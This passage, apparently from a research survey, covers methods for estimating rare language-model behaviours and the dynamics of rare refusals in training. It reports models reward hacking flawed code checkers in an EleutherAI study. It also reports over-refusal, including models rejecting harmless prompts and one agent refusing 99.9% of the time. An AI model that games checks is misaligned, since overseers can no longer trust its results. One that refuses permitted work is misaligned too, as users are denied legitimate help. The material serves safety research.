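The highest success rate on any one prompt can matter more for training than the average across prompts. Suppose the average over 10,000 prompts is one in a million. The rate could be the same on all of them, or it could be 1% on one prompt and zero on the rest. The first success takes about a million rollouts either way. If the rate is the same everywhere, the second success will probably be on a different prompt, and each prompt remains far too hard to learn. If one prompt has a 1% rate, 15% of the groups of 16 rollouts on that prompt contain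 a success. Training can then make the behaviour common there, and it may spread to other prompts because the same weights handle them all.

### Importance sampling

Direct sampling is a poor way to measure rates far below 1/k, because nearly every sample is a failure. Importance sampling instead draws responses from another distribution, q, in which the behaviour is common. It then weights each success by the ratio of its probability under the base model π₀ to its probability under q:

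estimate = average over samples from q of [ h(y) · π₀(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

Here h(y) is 1 if the response y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The ratio is easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including text that another model wrote. If q gives a nonzero probability to every response that shows the behaviour, the estimate is correct on average.

In a small example, the base model can reach the behaviour by two routes, A and B, with a combined rate of 10 in a million. The table compares two altered models that could serve as q. Both show the behaviour about half the time.

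| | Base model | Altered model 1 | Weight | Altered model 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.00001 | 50% | 0.000002 |
| Route B | 9 in a million | 40% | 0.0000225 | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| Neither | the rest | 50% | 0 | 49.99% | 0 |

A typical set of 100 samples from model 1 contains 10 responses by route A and 40 by route B. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 100 gives 10 in a million, the true rate. Direct sampling would take about 100,000 attempts to find one example.

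A typical set from model 2 contains 50 responses, all by route A, and gives an estimate of one in a million, a tenth of the true value. About 1% of sets include a response by route B, and its large weight raises the estimate to about 900 in a million. These rare overestimates make the average correct, but 99 testers out of 100 would get the low estimate, and nothing in their samples would show that they had missed the main route.

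Long responses make this harder, because the weight is a product of one probability ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

### Random prompts and single tokens

Research on such estimates in language models began with a simplified problem, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token and all the randomness comes from the prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token.

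The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could run each on 2^32 prompts, about 4.3 billion, and measure the true rates. They then chose target tokens with rates between 10^-9 and 10^-5 and gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Two of their methods used importance sampling, searching for prompts that made the target token more likely. Two others fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated to the rare cases. The better of these two split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, turning n real activations into n² synthetic ones.

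Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and all four methods did at least slightly better than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because it doesn't require finding an input that produces the behaviour. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A behaviour can therefore have a nonzero rate that is possible to estimate even when a search finds no examples.

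Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the same benchmark, the methods that search for prompts often estimated the rarest rates as exactly zero. These false zeros make a rare behaviour look absent. Wu and Hilton had corrected them with a curve fitted to the true rates, but a developer would not know those rates in practice.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into likelier steps. It starts with many activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top-ranked token. It keeps those above a threshold, makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold and repeats. If one in ten activations passes at each of six thresholds, the estimated rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

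The new method was less biased than Wu and Hilton's recombination method, which tended to overestimate the rarest rates, but the recombination method scored better when underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates. The new method also draws its copies from a fitted distribution, so some may be activations that no real prompt would produce. Both papers cover only single-token outputs, whereas most behaviours that matter to a developer take a whole response.

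### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete responses. They first gave 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to be safe, and used another model to judge the responses. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled responses |
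|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

An ordinary test with one response per request would have missed most of this behaviour. But some of the difference may come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless response in 10,000, a set of 10,000 harmless responses would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one flagged response. Detecting rarer behaviours therefore requires a more accurate judge.

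To use importance sampling, Angell and colleagues altered each model to make harmful responses common, while keeping it close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay manageable. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 10^-4. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful responses 95% of the time.

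The comparison is less reliable for the rarest responses because the reference rates came from 10,000 samples, and a response with a rate of 10^-4 appears only once on average in that many. The researchers also left out requests that produced no harmful response in those samples, which are the hardest cases for telling rare from absent.

Another model then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the wording that produced the most harm. Failing to find a behaviour with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that other prompts won't produce it, even prompts that mean the same thing.

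Another method uses no importance weights. In a 2026 experiment, researchers mixed the output scores of Qwen3-4B with those of a variant that complied with harmful requests more often. As the mixture approached the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line. The researchers measured the rate where compliance was common, then extended the line to estimate the original model's rate.

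The test used requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row, and the method had to predict which ones the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 rollouts. It did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and better than importance sampling. But the test measures how well the method separates these two groups of requests, not how accurate its estimated rates are. A straight line on a logarithmic scale also never reaches zero, so the method would give a positive rate even for an absent behaviour. If the variant and the original tend to comply in different ways, the line may track a way of complying that the original rarely uses.

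In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on much rarer events, down to a probability of 10^-9, for which they had independent estimates of the true rates. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for drifting from the original. They strengthened the penalty whenever a few heavily weighted samples began to dominate the estimate. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this one needs no examples of the event to start, but it needs a score for how close a response is to showing the event.

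For the simplest events, the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at rates between 10^-7 and 10^-9, even counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate for events rarer than 10^-7. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 10^-8 from one of 10^-5. In a training run, the rarer event would take thousands of batches to appear, and the other about a dozen. However, the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and token events are much easier to define than harmful conduct.

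*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method pauses at intervals and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the behaviour, judging partly from the model's internal activations. It then copies responses in sparsely filled groups and drops some in crowded ones. Copies split the original response's weight in the estimate, so a response with a weight of 0.001 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.0001 each. The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the responses, but bad groupings make it noisier, and it can still be zero if no promising beginning turns up.

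Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly edited responses, favouring edits that moved a chosen score towards extreme values, then corrected their probability estimates for this preference. They looked for text with an unusually high reading age from an 8-million-parameter model that generates children's stories. Using about as many tokens as 4 million direct samples, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Many of the extreme texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times. The method depends on a score that changes gradually, and Yang and colleagues report that it found no examples of their events with rates below about 10^-5.

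### A missed route to reward hacking

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI tested importance sampling on reward hacks, here meaning programs that pass a flawed checker without solving the problem. The researchers wrote coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers and included a hint about the flaw in each problem. They used SFT to train GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on some types of hack, then tracked how often it used other types.

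To estimate how often the subject model wrote hacks, the researchers trained a second copy of it to write them and took the opening words of that copy's reasoning. They had the subject model continue from those words, and weighted each resulting hack by how likely the subject model was to have written the opening itself. For comparison, they measured the rate directly at the earlier checkpoints, with 64 attempts per problem.

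| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. A developer who trusted it would expect the first hack after about 41,000 batches of 8,192 rollouts, but the measured rate implies about two hacks per batch. The measured rate rests on only two hacks in roughly 10,000 attempts, but even if the true rate were ten times lower, the estimate would still be about 10,000 times too low. Later estimates came within a factor of four of the measured rates, but by then hacks were common enough to count directly. The last three estimates were above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

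The early estimates failed in the same way as model 2 in the example above. The borrowed openings steered the subject towards deliberate hacking, but most of its early hacks came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code exploiting the flaw. The researchers searched the reasoning before each hack for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". They found none for three of the four hacks at checkpoint 6 and 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, but by checkpoint 44 this was true of only 32 of 192. A word search can miss a plan described in other terms, but the change over training fits the improvement in the estimates.

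For four of the more complicated hack types, direct sampling found no examples before checkpoint 25. It used about 4,000 attempts across 62 problems at each checkpoint, so the average rate could still have been as high as 0.0008. At checkpoint 25, the importance-sampling estimate for these types was 0.00081, close to the measured rate of 0.00099. Importance sampling may work better for hacks that require a deliberate plan, though its estimates improved for every type at around the same time.

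The trend in the estimates was a better guide than their size. The trend over the first few checkpoints correctly separated the six cases where hacking later exceeded 10% from the ten where it did not. This was an easy test, because eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated or differently misaligned data, and a developer would have to make the same distinction within a single run.

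All the checkpoints were trained by SFT on hacks, not by reinforcement learning, so the measured rates are not those of a model that discovers hacks by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the accidental hacks that the estimates missed would be among the first to earn a reward.

### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

A developer may also want to know how often a behaviour would occur on prompts that nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the rate of a behaviour on each prompt in a small set and used the highest rates to predict the maximum in a much larger set.

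Jones and colleagues' forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest rate, meaning the rate on the worst prompt, towards zero by a constant factor. Suppose the highest rate is about 10^-8 among 100 prompts and 10^-4 among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^-2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^-1 for 100,000. A behaviour that looked almost impossible among 100 prompts would happen once in ten tries on the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest rates in the small set.

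They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed rates, was too low 72% of the time. Evidently, the extreme prompts are a better guide to still more extreme ones than typical prompts are.

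Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute without sampling. They could therefore measure extremely low rates, but this left out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test with sampled responses, they counted any response that contained a key term, and the forecasts were still accurate, with 75% correct about whether the highest rate would exceed one half.

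The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is especially likely to produce the behaviour. With a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also cover this case by combining the measured rates with the predicted extremes.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that the model stays the same, so it suits a deployed model better than one in training. The largest forecasts went only about a thousand times beyond the test set. Before training begins, though, a forecast could indicate whether a large set of prompts is likely to include a few that produce a seemingly absent behaviour often enough to reinforce it.

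## How many samples before a rare refusal appears

A developer may want a model to refuse harmful requests, or to say when a question has no answer, which researchers call abstention. Reinforcement learning can directly strengthen either kind of refusal only after the model has produced one. Some refusals are common enough to appear in the first batch, while others may be too rare to find.

### Common refusals and rare ones

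In a 2024 test, three base models without chat fine-tuning refused an average of 48% of 100 plainly harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Two of the base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pretraining text, but the third, LLaMA 1, predates ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests, sometimes by claiming not to understand them. The refusal rate also depends on the prompt. Another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests after a bare prompt and all of them after an introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant.

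Current models vary much more. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design, five times each. The target proteins ranged from ordinary human ones to toxins, and many of the requests were legitimate research. In May 2026, strict refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%, or from 0.6% to 94.9% by another count in the paper. The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven models refused them in all 75 attempts, but Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts.

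These rates describe a service, which may include more than the model, such as a content filter. On the 15 requests, all the refusals from Anthropic's models came from a filter outside the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a separate classifier stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5, while the model wrote 790 refusals. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the refusals the model writes, so p may be far lower than the published refusal rate.

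Refusals are rarer when nothing about the prompt looks wrong. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used a language model to make competition mathematics problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. (This is a different team from the Song and colleagues who counted final answers.) Every prompt told the model being tested to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable problems, four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters abstained on 0% to 2% of the unanswerable ones. The test had only 246 problems, so when the measured rate rounds to zero, the true rate could be close to 1% or as low as one in a million. Few rates have been measured for other tasks that look ordinary, such as a routine coding job with a harmful purpose.

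### Counting the rollouts

Suppose a share f of the training prompts calls for refusal, and the model refuses each of those prompts with probability p. A random rollout is then a useful refusal with probability f · p, so by the 1/p rule the first one takes on average

1/(f · p) rollouts

If 1% of prompts call for refusal and the model refuses them once in 10,000 attempts, the first useful refusal takes a million rollouts on average, or about 122 batches of 8,192. A 95% chance of seeing one takes about 366 batches. The next table gives the number of batches needed for a 95% chance at other values. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that p stays fixed until the first useful refusal appears.

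| Share of prompts that call for refusal (f) | p = 10^-2 | p = 10^-3 | p = 10^-4 | p = 10^-5 | p = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37 | 366 | 3,660 | 36,600 | 366,000 |
| 1% | 4 | 37 | 366 | 3,660 | 36,600 |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 37 | 366 | 3,660 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 4 | 37 | 366 |

A developer can choose f by choosing the prompts. If p is one in 10,000, raising f from 1% to 50% cuts the average wait from a million rollouts to 20,000. Raising f to 100% cuts it to 10,000, and only a higher p can reduce it further.

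Among the prompts that call for refusal, choosing those the model refuses most often can raise p. The average rate can be one in 10,000 even if a few prompts have a rate of 1%, and training on those few would produce a refusal in about 100 rollouts. Finding them by sampling would take many of the rollouts this saves, but a developer could instead compute the probability the model assigns to a fixed list of refusals on each prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracks this probability during fine-tuning. It leaves out refusals that are worded differently, so it is better for ranking prompts than for estimating p.

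The wait for the first refusal also depends on the size of the training set. In a set of 17,000 prompts, like DAPO's, the 1% where refusing is useful comes to 170 prompts. With 16 rollouts per prompt, one pass through the data gives 2,720 rollouts on those prompts. If one in 10,000 of them is a refusal, the first would take nearly four passes on average, and the first on any particular prompt would take 625. The model could therefore learn only if a refusal on one prompt made refusals on the others more likely.

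### After the first refusal

The first refusal has no effect unless the grader recognises it. Song and colleagues' checker accepted only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that explained why a problem had no solution but left the box empty received no reward. If the grader recognises a fraction g of useful refusals, the average wait rises to 1/(f · p · g) samples.

A grader can also reward harmless responses that aren't refusals. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* that when someone asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, a blank response or a remark about sweet cocktails can earn a high safety reward. If such responses appear once in 1,000 rollouts and real refusals once in 10,000, about 91% of the rewards go to the non-refusals.

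After the refusal first appears, it has to recur before it becomes common. By the toy model's estimate, becoming common takes about ten times as long as the first appearance. With f at 1% and p at one in 10,000, that would be about 1,280 batches, even if every refusal helps equally on all the prompts that call for one.

Meanwhile, the ordinary prompts teach the model not to refuse. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a formula for this when a model chooses between two kinds of response. For a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, the expected push towards refusing on one prompt is

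(n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (average reward for refusing − average reward for answering)

where n is the group size and h is the probability of refusing. The factor h(1 − h) is tiny when refusals are very rare or almost universal, because few groups then contain both kinds of response.

An update on one prompt also affects the model's answers to other prompts. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect on a logic task in which the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one of the two types of problem moved the model's verdicts on both types about equally, a coupling of about 1.

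Their formula gives a rough condition for rare refusals to grow. Let q be the rate at which the model mistakenly refuses ordinary prompts, and a its accuracy when it answers them. Suppose the reward is 1 for a useful refusal or a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If p and q are small and the coupling is 1, useful refusals become more common only when

f · p > (1 − f) · a · q

If a is one half and f is 1%, p must be about 50 times as large as q. If f is 10%, p needs to be only 4.5 times as large. A model that refuses the right prompts only slightly more often than the wrong ones could therefore refuse less and less during training, even though it earns a reward for every useful refusal. The coupling may be much weaker when harmful prompts look very different from ordinary ones, so the condition probably matters most for refusals on ordinary-looking tasks.

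The same arithmetic applies to refusals that a developer wants to remove. If 1% of prompts provoke a mistaken refusal once in 10,000 attempts, the first one also takes a million rollouts on average, and until then training cannot penalise it directly. A rare failure to refuse is just as hard to correct, but *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that sampling the same prompt repeatedly can expose it.

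Behaviour can still change through generalisation. No prompt in Song and colleagues' ordinary training runs called for abstention, but one model's abstention rate on a separate set of unanswerable problems fell from 30% to 8%. This was presumably because "I don't know" received no reward on the answerable problems, so the model learned to avoid it everywhere. Kim and colleagues added harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, such as questions with alarming words in them, so that mistaken refusals appeared in training and lost reward. The model then refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe.

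### What abstention training shows

No study seems to have measured how long a rare refusal takes to appear during reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who replaced part of the training data with unanswerable problems and rewarded "I don't know" on them. Each run had 200 steps of 1,024 rollouts, so the number of rollouts on unanswerable problems is their share of the training data times 204,800. The last two columns give approximate average abstention rates on three sets of unanswerable questions.

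| Share unanswerable | Rollouts on unanswerable problems (calculated) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | below 20% | 15% |
| 1% | 2,000 | below 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 80% | 15% |
| 30% | 61,000 | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 102,000 | 95% | 95% |

Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable made little difference to either model. The small number of useful refusals could explain this by itself. If a model abstains on 1% of unanswerable problems, a 1% share gives it about one useful refusal every ten steps, or 20 in the whole run. The push from ordinary prompts would make this worse, and the condition above also predicts that a 10% share would work much better than 1%. But Song and colleagues used PPO and did not report how often the models abstained on answerable problems, so we can't use their results to test the condition.

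Refusals were fairly common at the start of these runs. All four models began with refusal rates between 0% and 20%. At a 5% refusal rate, with unanswerable questions making up 10% of prompts, the first batch would contain about five useful refusals. The two instruction-tuned models reached their final level within about 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had no SFT, took 100 to 150. To measure how long a rarer refusal takes to appear, researchers could suppress refusals to known rates, as Clay and colleagues did with a film quote, and record when the first rewarded refusal appears at each share of unanswerable prompts.

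The abstention also spread beyond mathematics. With a 10% share, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 1% to 94%. But the tests included no answerable factual questions, so the model may just have become more willing to say "I don't know" about facts. Accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by 0 to 5 percentage points on most benchmarks and by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems. Some of this drop may come from bad training data, since about 13% of the altered problems the researchers checked were not properly unanswerable.

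Reinforcement learning can also make abstention common without training on unanswerable questions. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained at first, even on questions it got wrong. After training with a reward that discouraged false statements, it abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The paper attributes this to an ability to express uncertainty that the model had already learned in earlier training.

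### When refusals take over

Once a model has found a refusal, it is often at risk of learning to refuse too much. On a question the model nearly always gets wrong, refusing is the easiest way to score above the rest of the group. *KARL* (2026) shows that with GRPO's normalisation, abstaining gets a positive advantage in a group with no correct answers if it earns any more than a wrong answer does. The size of the reward hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If fifteen wrong answers earn 0 and one refusal earns 0.05, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it had earned 1.

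This may explain a result from *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), where a refusal reward of just 0.05 led a search agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. *KARL* describes the same problem: a model abstains so much early in training that it never finds the correct answers. Rewarding only correct answers, by contrast, eliminated abstention.

Whether a model learns to answer or abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then earns more on average than abstaining if the model's accuracy is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) points out, however hard the training questions are. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on grade-school mathematics with a model that was right in about 70% of its attempts. With λ at about 9, where the threshold is 90%,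 the model ended up declining at least 97% of the test problems. With λ at about 3, where the threshold is 75%, it kept answering, presumably because its accuracy rose above the threshold before it learned to abstain on most problems.

A reward that quickly makes a rare refusal more common can therefore also spread it to questions the model could learn to answer. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on harmful prompts alone, which maximises f. The reward soon levelled off, the responses became short, and the model also refused harmless requests.

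### Showing the model how to refuse

SFT avoids the wait for a first refusal by training on written ones. Lu and colleagues cite Bianchi and colleagues (2023) as finding that a model responds safely to about 95% of harmful prompts when about 5% of its SFT data consists of harmful prompts paired with refusals. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and one with 1.5 billion parameters to 75%. A thousand written refusals is far less data than the million rollouts RL can need to produce one refusal when 1% of prompts are harmful and the model refuses one in 10,000 of those.

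But Lu and colleagues' models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together during training. The researchers found that the two kinds of prompt produced very similar gradients, so an update on one also affected the other. Bottman and Oblomkov measured the same kind of coupling.

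Training a model to refuse immediately, without any reasoning, can do even more harm. In Lee, Park and colleagues' *ThinkSafe* (2026), one such method caused Qwen3-0.6B to reject 83.6% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 5.2%, and lowered its average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 45.0% to 40.6%.

SFT on safe examples doesn't reliably work either. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two models on the same safety data, written by DeepSeek's R1. The safety score rose by 0.39 for a model descended from R1 but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite, though Granite started from a higher score. Reinforcement learning on the same data made the R1 descendant safer and better at mathematics than SFT did. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, SFT left the search agent's refusal rate at around 10% to 13%. A few refusals in the training data may be enough to teach a model to refuse obviously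 harmful requests, but it needs to learn more than a stock phrase to recognise a question it can't answer.

### A light start before reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues used a short round of SFT to prepare a 1.5-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning. They trained it for three epochs at a low learning rate on about 3,600 of R1's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts, including the reasoning. Some of the responses were unsafe, because the aim was to teach the model to think about safety before answering. After this stage, the model refused fewer harmless prompts and was only slightly safer. Most of the gain in safety came from the GRPO stage, which used 2,000 prompts and about 48,000 rollouts.

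Heavier SFT, with six epochs and a higher learning rate, led to a worse balance between safety and mistaken refusals after reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues attribute this to less varied responses, which left less for reinforcement learning to explore. Lighter SFT seems to work by making responses to the same harmful prompt more varied, so that their rewards differ. But the model was already instruction-tuned and could refuse, so the experiment does not show how much SFT is needed for a model that rarely refuses.

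*RULE* (2025) may be more relevant to that question. It trained models to refuse questions about material they were supposed to forget, though the questions otherwise looked ordinary. Without SFT on refusals first, the models still refused too few of these questions after reinforcement learning, even though an instruction had steered the first samples towards refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also begins with SFT, using roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions so that the model does not start out biased towards answering or abstaining.

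### Refusals from the model itself

The model can often supply an example of a refusal if it is told to refuse. Lee, Park and colleagues began each harmful prompt with an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted and fine-tuned the model on them without the instruction. For comparison, they sampled without the instruction and kept a prompt only if five responses in a row were safe. A prompt that gets a safe response half the time has only about a 3% chance of passing, so this second method mostly collects prompts the model already handles well, and it did not make Qwen3-8B safer.

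On Qwen3-0.6B, the method with the instruction took about 3 hours, including data generation, compared with 21.3 hours for GRPO. It cut the average rate of harmful responses and mistaken refusals from 48.2% to 29.7%, while GRPO cut it to 37.0%. GRPO scored slightly higher on reasoning, 45.7% against 44.0%. This is good evidence that asking for a refusal takes less time than waiting for one to appear, at least with a model that can already refuse.

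*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation, in which only a frozen copy of the model is given the instruction. The model being trained doesn't have to sample a refusal, because the copy can raise the probability of a refusing word that the model did not sample.

This suits refusals because the model decides early in its response whether to refuse. Fu and colleagues found that the model's probabilities differed most from the copy's in the first ten tokens, where the model chooses between an opening such as "Sure" and a refusal. SFT gives equal weight to every token in the response, including the many unrelated to that decision. The table compares self-distillation with SFT on the model's own refusals, using the same prompts. All figures are percentages averaged over several benchmarks.

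| Model | Method | Harmful responses | Mistaken refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 65.9 | 1.7 | 51.7 |
| | SFT on own refusals | 19.0 | 14.8 | 44.3 |
| | Self-distillation | 15.4 | 6.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 49.2 | 0.2 | 71.4 |
| | SFT on own refusals | 13.8 | 4.6 | 67.8 |
| | Self-distillation | 3.9 | 11.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 27.3 | 0.8 | 84.0 |
| | SFT on own refusals | 1.1 | 8.1 | 83.3 |
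| | Self-distillation | 1.9 | 6.2 | 86.6 |

Self-distillation preserved reasoning better than SFT in all three models, though the smallest still lost almost 4 points. Mistaken refusals rose with both methods, and for the 1.7-billion-parameter model they rose more with self-distillation. Self-distillation can also take a lot of computation. In Lee, Park and colleagues' own test of a similar method, training took 37.2 hours, longer than with GRPO.

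Training with an instruction can work only if the instruction itself makes the model respond safely more often. Fu and colleagues tried 30 instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe response into a safe one. Among the instructions they used for training, this rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and in each of three models a higher rate led to fewer harmful responses after training. They compared only three instructions per model, but a developer can measure this rate before training for any rare refusal. If a model refuses once in 10,000 attempts without an instruction and 78% of the time with one, it is already able to refuse, and the developer doesn't need to wait for a refusal to appear by chance. If the instruction barely changes the rate, the model may not know how to refuse in that situation, or may not recognise why it should. Lee, Park and colleagues warn that their method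 may fail for this reason on base models without safety training.
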